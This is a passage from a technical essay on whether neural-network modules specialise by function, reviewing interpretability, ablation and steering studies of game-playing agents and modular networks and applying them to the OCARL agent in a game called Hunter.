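Parts of a network can also specialise by direction without any pressure to use fewer connections. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent's network consists mainly of convolutional layers, each with a set of channels. Each channel applies the same small filter across the whole image to map where something occurs.

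The researchers inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state. They found 20 that mark where a box will move in a particular direction and 10 that do the same for the agent. Another 29 combine several directions, while only 8 mainly mark the locations of targets, boxes or the agent. The rest hold the next action or have no clear meaning. The network does distinguish boxes from the agent, but most of the channels with a clear role represent movement.

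Their interventions support these labels. Editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases. When they erased what the 59 movement channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the gap, because erasing this information from 37 randomly chosen movement channels still lowered the share by 41.3%. The main results held in four other independently trained networks.

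### Four targets in the same channels

Heist is a maze game in which the agent has to reach a gem. Up to three locked doors block the way, and the agent must collect the blue, green and red keys in that order to open them. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a 2026 LessWrong summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes an agent with five convolutional layers that mastered the game after about 800 million steps of training.

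The researchers built a T-shaped maze and recorded the agent's route through it. At each step, they gave the network four versions of the image, which differed only in the object at the end of the route (one of the three keys or the gem). They then averaged each channel's activation over its whole map. In the later layers, no channel was reserved for one object, and the same channels responded to all four at different levels. These levels rose and fell together over the route, with an average correlation of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in a later one.

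These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The four images contain the same maze and the same agent, so most of what a channel responds to is identical. Even a channel reserved for blue keys could produce a perfect correlation. If the maze and the agent give it average activations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 over three steps, and a blue key adds 0.1 each time, then the sequence with the key (0.3, 0.6, 0.4) and the sequence without it (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) have a correlation of 1. The more informative findings are that the same channel has a different level for each object and that changing the level changes what the agent does.

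The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent normally went to the blue key 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went to the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52% of trials. Adding the same number everywhere provides no information about where the green key is, so the network must already have represented that location. The layer's overall activation level influenced which object the agent pursued.

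The researchers propose that strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around it rise to near zero. Over one episode, one channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a constant early in the game may therefore make the board resemble a later stage, when the blue key is already gone. This doesn't explain why subtracting a constant favours the red key, and the researchers are unsure why it does.

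The researchers also set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The agent then went to the remaining arm in every trial, although nothing blocked its way to the others. When they shuffled the objects, it still avoided the arms with zero activations, whatever they contained. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. These channels seem to mark places to visit rather than kinds of object.

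The agent does distinguish between the objects in its first layer, where five single channels detected blue keys with over 90% accuracy, another five detected red keys, and three detected the gem. Later layers combine this information. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, to look for object categories hidden in mixtures of channels. The new features responded to several objects, as the original channels had.

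The researchers studied one game and one small network, and most of the results come from a single saved copy of it. Other copies from the same training run marked places the same way, but the roles of individual channels drifted. The researchers warn that adding a constant puts the network in states that normal play doesn't produce, so this may redirect the agent through a different process from the one it normally uses to choose a target. Zero is within the normal range of activations, so the test with the blocked-out arms is better evidence.

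Heist also can't show how an agent would handle objects that call for opposite behaviours, because the agent should collect both the keys and the gem. They differ mainly in when it should collect them.

### Channels that track cheese

The Heist study built on earlier work with a simpler maze, where the only object was a piece of cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to that corner.

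About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels out of 128 that track the location of the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze, and checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. That action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mostly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

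Mini and colleagues could often redirect the agent by changing one activation out of 32,768. When they set an activation in a cheese channel to 5.5, the agent tended to go to the corresponding part of the maze, although there was no cheese there. They measured this with the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct route to the chosen square. Over all squares in their 13 by 13 mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

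As with the modules of the invented agent B, the cheese channels indicate where the cheese is, and the rest of the network determines whether the agent goes there. The agent sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

In a maze where cheese is the only object, a channel for cheese and a channel for any object worth reaching would respond in the same way. The cheese channels might have served several kinds of object if training had included them, so we can't conclude that an agent with one target reserves channels for it while an agent with four targets shares them.

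### Separate features for separate hazards

The clearest example of an agent separating object categories without category modules comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin while dodging stationary buzzsaws and moving enemies. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary convolutional network to play the game. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, they found combinations of channels that respond to specific objects, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

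They then edited the network's weights by hand to make the agent blind to one hazard at a time, and tested each version on 10,000 levels. These are the percentages of levels that the agent failed because of each hazard:

| Agent | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

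This is a double dissociation, and it is better evidence than the one in Hunter because routing by category did not guarantee any part of it. Counting failures by cause also shows what the agent can no longer handle.

The edit made the agent only partly blind to buzzsaws. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them. By that measure, the edit added about 39% of the failures that complete blindness would have. Further editing produced at most about 50% blindness without damaging other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

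The edits removed recognition of a hazard, which is not the same as a behaviour. The agent has to dodge both buzzsaws and enemies, and its later layers could contain one dodging rule for both. In those layers, Hilton and colleagues found mixtures of objects that they could not easily interpret. The features also don't match object categories exactly, since one responds only to enemies moving left.

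### Modules with unexpected roles

A network with built-in modules may still divide work among them in ways its designers did not plan. Ye, Batra and colleagues (2020), in *Auxiliary Tasks Speed Up Learning PointGoal Navigation*, trained an agent to reach a given location in unfamiliar houses. The agent has seven modules with memory, each with its own additional task. Five learn to predict future camera views, up to 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps ahead. An attention step sets how much each module contributes to the agent's decision.

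Ye and colleagues excluded one module at a time from a trained agent and scored its navigation from 0 to 1, with higher scores for reaching the goal by a shorter route. The intact agent scored 0.712. Excluding most modules individually made little difference, but excluding the 8-step module lowered the score to 0.233. The agent also navigated poorly with only that module, scoring 0.225.

The amount of attention a module received was a poor guide to its importance. The agent attended to the 16-step module very often, especially when turning, yet excluding it lowered the score only to 0.706. Ye and colleagues suggest that many modules may carry the same information, but they could not explain why the 8-step module mattered so much.

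These results come from one training run, in which the agent mostly attended to the 1-step and 2-step modules when it stopped. In other runs, it attended to different modules, such as the 4-step one. Ye and colleagues conclude that the additional tasks do not consistently determine what a module specialises in.

### Which explanation fits best

The agents differ in several ways that could affect how their networks divide:

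| Task | What the agent must deal with | Fixed order of targets | Network | Penalty on connections | Main division found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with obstacles | Goal and obstacles | No | Two small hidden layers | Yes | Axis of movement |
| Sokoban | Boxes and targets | No | Three recurrent layers | No | Direction, and whether a box or the agent moves |
| Heist | Three keys and a gem | Yes | Five convolutional layers | No | Places still to visit |
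| Cheese maze | Cheese | No | Fifteen convolutional layers | No | Location of the cheese |
| CoinRun | Coin and several hazards | No | Five convolutional layers | No | Kinds of object, in the middle layer |

The number of targets doesn't explain the results by itself. It fits the contrast between Heist and the cheese maze, but the CoinRun agent must also handle several kinds of object and has separate features for them. CoinRun has only one thing to collect, though, so the number of targets might still matter when all of them call for the same behaviour.

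The fixed order in Heist is a more likely reason for its shared channels. An agent that always collects the blue key, then the green, then the red and then the gem mainly needs to track its progress. An activation level that rises during the game could do this without a separate channel for each target. The agent prefers the blue key even in a maze without locks, which suggests that it learned the order itself. One could test this by training the same network on a version in which the order changes from game to game and the image shows the current order. If separate channels for the keys then appeared, the fixed order would probably be the cause of the sharing.

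Network size could also matter, because a small network has fewer channels to reserve for each object. But the Heist researchers modelled their small network on the one Hilton and colleagues used, and that network did separate kinds of object in CoinRun, so small size alone does not prevent separation. Repeating the Heist study with the full 15-layer network would show whether size had any effect in that game.

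The sparsity penalty clearly made Soligo and colleagues' modules more isolated, but it may not have determined their functions, since the Sokoban network represents directions without such a penalty. Replacing the horizontal and vertical coordinates in the grid tasks with distance and angle would help test what did. If the modules still corresponded to axes, the set of actions would be the more likely explanation; otherwise, the input format would be.

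Variety in training may also affect whether agents separate object categories. Hilton and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on different numbers of levels, and two researchers estimated what share of the agents' features were interpretable. The estimates ranged from 4% to 53% for 100 levels and from 70% to 96% for 100,000. Hilton and colleagues suggest that interpretable features form when training is varied enough, though they call the idea highly unproven. The Heist agent trained on an unlimited supply of mazes, so a shortage of levels can't explain its shared channels, but its targets always came in the same order.

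None of these studies compares agents that differ only in how many behaviours their objects require, which is the most important comparison for Hunter. In Hunter, an ordinary agent has to consider both cows and zombies when it moves, so it might well use the same part of its network for both. Only zombies need to be shot, so a separate part for shooting seems more likely.

The Heist and CoinRun agents distinguish kinds of object in their early or middle layers, but their later layers combine that information. OCARL routes objects by category after its encoder and attention step, shortly before the shared head, so it enforces the division at a stage where the other agents no longer clearly maintain it. Its modules could still encode chasing and avoiding, because routing may lead to a different solution, but the agents without this routing give little reason to expect that.

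## What a network's structure reveals about its function

A network can be divided into parts without each part having its own function. The networks that Soligo and colleagues trained with a penalty on long connections did split into parts with different roles, but these roles corresponded to axes of movement, which nobody could have predicted from the split alone. Other researchers have studied whether dividing a network makes its parts specialise at all.

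### Two modules that need to share one bit

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this on a network small enough to control completely. The basic version has two modules of 25 neurons each. All the neurons within a module connect to one another, but only a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the two modules exist. Each module receives an image of one handwritten digit.

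If both digits are odd or both are even, the correct answer is the first digit. Otherwise it is the second, so the answer for 0 and 3 is 3. The network also learns the reverse rule, to balance the task. The task is close to ideal for a division of labour because each module can recognise its own digit without help and needs only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even.

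Structural modularity is the degree to which connections are denser within groups of units than between them. The usual measure, $Q$, is the share of connections that lie within modules, minus the share expected if the connections were random. With $n$ neurons per module, there are $2n^2$ connections within the modules and $2pn^2$ between them. Random connections would fall within a module half of the time, so

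$$Q = \frac{2n^2}{2n^2 + 2pn^2} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

$Q$ is 0 if every possible connection exists and approaches 0.5 as the connections between the modules disappear. For $p = 0.1$, $Q$ is $0.9/2.2$, or about 0.41, which Béna and Goodman regard as very modular. But the modules still have about 62 of the 625 possible connections in each direction to carry one bit.

They measured functional specialisation in three ways:

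- **Probing:** They froze the trained network and trained a second one to name each digit from the output of a single module.
- **Ablation:** They trained a readout to name the digits from both modules, then masked one module and measured the loss of accuracy for each digit.
- **Correlation:** They held one digit fixed, varied the other, and measured how similar a module's activity remained.

Each method scores how closely a module is tied to each digit, rescaled so that 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one. A module's specialisation is the difference between its two scores. Suppose a probe of the first module names that module's own digit correctly 95% of the time and the other digit 40% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the rescaled scores are 0.94 and 0.33, a difference of 0.61. If the probe could name the other digit 90% of the time, the difference would be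 only 0.06. The network's overall score is high only if the two modules specialise in opposite digits.

All three measures of specialisation stayed low even when $Q$ was above 0.4, and rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5. The preprint of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, first posted in 2021, likewise reports that structural modularity does not guarantee specialisation except at extreme levels. The preprint has several versions, so it helps to check which one a quotation comes from.

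A high score on these measures also does not show that a module encodes a separate behaviour. A module could score highly just by recognising its digit, while later layers do everything else, as in the invented agent B.

### Conditions that favour specialisation

In the published version, Béna and Goodman also examine when modules do specialise. One condition is that the environment has separable features. They varied how often the two digits were the same. When the digits usually matched, the modules did not specialise, because each digit could be predicted from the other. Specialisation was stronger when the two modules received letters from different sets, so that learning to read one set helped less with the other.

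However, a network may not keep features separate just because they are separable. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports that networks given a task with two independent memory channels mixed the two unless training also reduced the information shared between groups of neurons.

Scarce resources also encourage specialisation, but which resource matters most depends on the inputs each module receives. If each module receives only one digit, the number of connections between the modules has the most influence. If both modules receive both digits, module size matters more, and the modules specialise once a single one is too small to recognise both digits.

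Three features of the layout increased specialisation: separate inputs, a narrow layer of five neurons before the output, and a shared readout. When each module had its own readout and the more confident one determined the answer, a single module often produced every answer. That module needed information about both digits, so it scored low on specialisation, although this could also be called a division of labour in which one module produces the answer and the other supplies information.

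Specialisation also changed while the network was processing a single pair of images. In networks with many connections between modules, it dropped as soon as the modules began to exchange signals. If the images were noisy, it kept falling because the modules always had something new to exchange. If one digit appeared before the other, both modules began to specialise in the first digit, and the second module switched to its own digit when that appeared. Measurements taken one time step apart could therefore lead to different conclusions.

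OCARL passes each image through its modules only once, so it has no equivalent of this gradual exchange. However, attention can make a module's computation vary from board to board.

### Why stray information prevents specialisation

In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) studied the question mathematically, using linear networks, whose learning can be calculated exactly. They used tasks such as finding an object from a description. The object is large or small, square or circular, and red or blue, so there are eight possible objects. The agent has to output a series of left and right turns that depends on these three features.

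The agent also receives a number unique to each object, and has to output a unique memorised behaviour for each one. It can therefore learn the turns either from the features or by memorising the turn for each number. Both methods work on familiar objects, but only learning from the features works on new ones.

Learning from features takes far fewer examples. If we code each feature as 1 or −1, the eight objects form four pairs of opposites, such as the large red square and the small blue circle. Three examples are enough to learn the turns, provided that no two of them are opposites. The probability of this for three objects chosen at random is

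$$\frac{\binom{4}{3} \times 2^3}{\binom{8}{3}} = \frac{32}{56} \approx 57\%$$

With four random objects, the probability of having enough information rises to 91%. A network that learns the whole task as one problem needs all eight.

Jarvis and colleagues proved that an undivided network never learns to rely on the features alone, for any task of this type. Nor does a separate module for the turns if it also receives the object's number. The module specialised only when the features and numbers went to entirely separate modules.

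A module that is supposed to recognise the colour red may instead learn to detect other features that often appear with it. If many of the red things in its training images are Ferraris, for example, it may learn to detect the logo or other parts of a car. It would then work well on Ferraris but badly when the task is to find a red ball.

They also trained nonlinear networks on images of three digits side by side, both to name each digit and to give each whole number from 0 to 999 its own label. In an undivided network, learning the thousand labels interfered with learning the digits. In a network with separate layers for the two outputs, the digit part made almost no errors on new images. Both halves of that network received the whole image, so the division was less strict than in the linear case, but it was probably enough because the images contain nothing like the object's unique number.

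OCARL's cow module doesn't meet the strict condition, because attention can supply it with information about zombies. If the agent trains on mixed boards, the module can come to depend on that information. If it trains on cows and zombies separately, no zombies are present while the cow module is in use. This fits the finding that agents that had never seen the two together succeeded, while the version in which one network processed everything failed. But the proofs cover linear networks that learn from correct answers, so they can only suggest an explanation for an agent that learns from reward.

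### Making groups of neurons compete

Specialised modules may emerge from how a network is used, even if wiring alone does not produce them. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons that compete for images. For each image, the network keeps only the group with the strongest activity and sets the others to zero. Two extra terms in the training loss, neither of which uses the images' labels, encourage a clear winner for each image and an even share of wins among the groups.

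This network was compared with an ordinary one and with one trained under a penalty that concentrates weights within groups. The main measure was the mutual information between an image's class and the group most active for that image. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and can't exceed $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ with four groups.

They also ran an ablation test. They assigned each class to the group that was most often the most active on its images, disabled each group in turn, and subtracted the loss of accuracy on other classes from the loss on the group's own classes. These are the results on 100 classes of photographs:

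| Network | Accuracy | Mutual information | Ablation gap, same layer | Ablation gap, next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.77% | 0.036 | 10.58 points | 6.77 points |
| Clustered weights | 57.67% | 0.049 | 21.90 points | 13.89 points |
| Competing groups | 57.84% | 0.649 | 10.99 points | 18.15 points |

Competition increased the mutual information about eighteenfold and lowered accuracy by roughly one point. Classes of the same broad kind, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance. Clustering the weights hardly changed the mutual information, and Rossigneux and Haroun conclude that the clustered modules did not develop meaningful roles. They add that the researchers who introduced the penalty also found no reliable increase in specialisation.

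The ablation results are less clear. In the layer where mutual information was measured, the gap was almost the same for the ordinary network and the competing groups, and about twice as large for the clustered network. The clustered network's gap is hard to interpret because the classes were divided so unevenly among its groups that it had the equivalent of only 2.5 groups. The ordinary network's gap also needs an explanation, since its "groups" are arbitrary blocks of neurons.

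One likely explanation is that the test assigns each class to the block that responds to it most strongly, so disabling that block removes more of the network's activity for that class than for others. A gap would then appear in any network, however it was divided. This suggests another control for OCARL, using the version that Yi and colleagues trained with one universal network in place of the category modules. They could have removed the neurons in that network that respond most strongly to zombies and compared the loss of return with the loss from disabling the zombie module.

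Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a network with the same competitive loss but left all the groups switched on. Its groups became associated with particular classes, but the network did worse when only the winning group stayed on. A group can therefore have a recognisable role and still depend on the others to carry it out.

A network's structure can still be informative about its function. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that clusters of neurons tended to coincide with specialised parts of a network, but its method is not designed to identify which sub-task a cluster performs. Functions can also separate in a network that was not designed with separate parts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of image networks that were trained on both faces and objects and developed a separate subnetwork for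 each.

### Removing transistors from a game processor

Structure doesn't settle what a part does, so researchers use ablation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), for example, uses it to decide whether a proposed division of a network is genuine, and considers damage to other functions as well as the intended one. But even an ablation that harms only one task can be misleading.

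Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this with a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console, removed one transistor at a time, and checked after each removal whether the processor could still start each of the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. For some of these, the only game that stopped was *Donkey Kong*, so by the logic of the ablation test in Hunter, those transistors would encode *Donkey Kong*.

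Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". A transistor helps perform a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that any program can use. Suppose one transistor matters only when an addition carries a 1 into the last position, and only *Donkey Kong* performs such an addition while starting up. Removing the transistor would then stop that game but not the other two. But the transistor has no connection with the game's barrels or ladders, and a fourth game might also need it.

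The set of games therefore determines what the transistor appears to do. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would be more informative if the processor repeated a single operation, such as one kind of sum. A failure would then be linked to that operation rather than to a game that combines thousands of them. For Hunter, this would mean testing one skill at a time, such as locating a zombie, stepping away from it or aiming at it, instead of testing whole episodes.

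Category routing makes the problem worse because it can make a general skill look specific to one category. A processor has one adder for all its games, so removing most of the adder's transistors would stop more than one game. OCARL has a separate module for each category, and two modules may learn the same computation. Suppose that the cow and zombie modules both learn to work out the direction from the hunter to an object. Disabling the zombie module removes this skill for zombies but leaves it for cows, so the skill looks zombie-specific even though it is as general as addition.

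With a processor, we could discover this by running a fourth game. In OCARL, only zombies reach the zombie module in normal play, so the equivalent is to send a different kind of object through it, as in a swap test.

### When removing less does more harm

How much an experimenter removes also matters. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a network of 19 neurons produced by simulated evolution to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. They removed each neuron and connection, first one at a time and then in many combinations.

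One output neuron stands for the action "do nothing". Removing it with all 11 of its connections did no harm, but cutting only one of them, the connection from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than any other single cut.

One input excites the "do nothing" neuron, and the neuron's connection to itself holds its activity down. Without that connection, the neuron becomes too active and outcompetes the other actions, so the player stands still too often. Cutting the excitatory input as well keeps the neuron quiet, and the score recovers. Removing the whole neuron did no harm because it cut both connections.

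The neuron thus ranked as unimportant when neurons were removed one at a time, but as the most important of all by Shapley values, which average over many combinations. Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single removal changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. These changes agreed with the ranking from single removals but not with the Shapley values. Two kinds of measurement can therefore agree and still both be poor guides to how the network works.

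The same could happen inside one of OCARL's modules. Suppose one unit in the cow module raises a feature that makes the head shoot, and another unit lowers it again. Replacing the whole module with zeros removes both effects, and the hunter doesn't shoot at cows, but removing only the second unit makes it shoot at them. An experimenter who disabled only whole modules would not discover that the cow module contains a signal to shoot and another that suppresses it.

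### Complete separation in a single layer

OCARL's modules have no connections to one another. If we consider only their layer and treat the five modules as equal in size, $Q$ is $1 - 1/5 = 0.8$, the highest possible value for five groups. This is the extreme at which Béna and Goodman found that modules specialise. But in their basic network, each module receives the raw image of its own digit, so without connections between modules, it can't get any information about the other digit. In OCARL, the encoder and the attention step can mix information before it reaches the modules, and the pooling step and the head combine it afterwards.

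*Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues that structural modularity leads to functional modularity only if paths of several steps also stay within the modules. A simplified version of OCARL shows why. Let $c$ and $z$ be the strengths of the signals from a cow and a zombie, and let attention add a fraction $a$ of each signal to the other. The cow module multiplies its input by $m_c$ and the zombie module multiplies its input by $m_z$. Their outputs are then

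$$\begin{pmatrix} m_c & 0 \\ 0 & m_z \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & a \\ a & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} c \\ z \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} m_c\,c + a\,m_c\,z \\ a\,m_z\,c + m_z\,z \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros in the first matrix represent the separation between the modules. The result has none of these zeros, so each module's output depends on both creatures.

Suppose that $m_c = m_z = 1$ and $a = 0.3$, and that the head adds the two outputs. The zombie's signal then has a total weight of 1.3. Disabling the zombie module by setting $m_z$ to 0 reduces this to 0.3, which still arrives through the cow module, and reduces the weight of the cow's signal from 1.3 to 1. On a board with no cow, the zombie's signal has no path through the cow module, so disabling the zombie module reduces the zombie's weight from 1 to 0. Testing with one kind of creature at a time therefore makes the modules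 look more separate than they are on a mixed board. In the real agent, the modules for walls, empty cells and the hunter provide similar alternative paths on every board.

The routing guarantees that an engineer can retrain or replace the zombie module alone without affecting play on boards with no zombies. But it doesn't show that what the agent has learned about zombies is stored only in that module.

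### Is built-in routing better evidence than wiring?

A defender of Yi and colleagues could reply that studies of wiring underestimate how separate OCARL's modules are. $Q$ only counts connections, and training can make a few connections strong enough to carry a great deal of information. In OCARL, training cannot send a cow's cell through the zombie module. Each cell also updates only the module that processes it, so the modules learn from different cells.

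Béna and Goodman's own results support this reply. Separate inputs and a common readout both increased specialisation in their networks, and OCARL has a version of each. Their two modules also specialised more when they received different sets of letters, and cows and zombies similarly look different and call for different responses. OCARL's fixed routing also prevents any module from taking over the others' work, which one module often did when Béna and Goodman gave each module its own readout.

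Routing by category is better evidence of specialisation than dense wiring within groups, so we should expect OCARL's modules to differ more than two loosely connected halves of an ordinary network would. But the modules' inputs are only partly separate, because attention gives each module access to information about other objects. Limited capacity, which also favours specialisation, may be missing too. A module with about 6,000 parameters probably has room for more than the response to one simple creature, though nobody has measured this.

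More importantly, the reply makes it likely only that modules specialise by object. A module that just locates zombies is as specialised in this sense as one that contains the rule for avoiding them.

The three measures of Béna and Goodman would show how far OCARL's modules specialise even by object. For probing, one could train a small network to predict the nearest zombie's position from the cow module's output on mixed boards. For correlation, one could move a distant zombie while keeping the cow and the hunter in place, and record how much the cow module's output changes. If the probe did no better than chance and the output stayed the same, the modules would be separate in the information they carry as well as in that one layer. If the probe succeeded, the cow module would be processing zombies too. Finding out which actions the modules favour would still require the decoder, retraining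 and swap tests.
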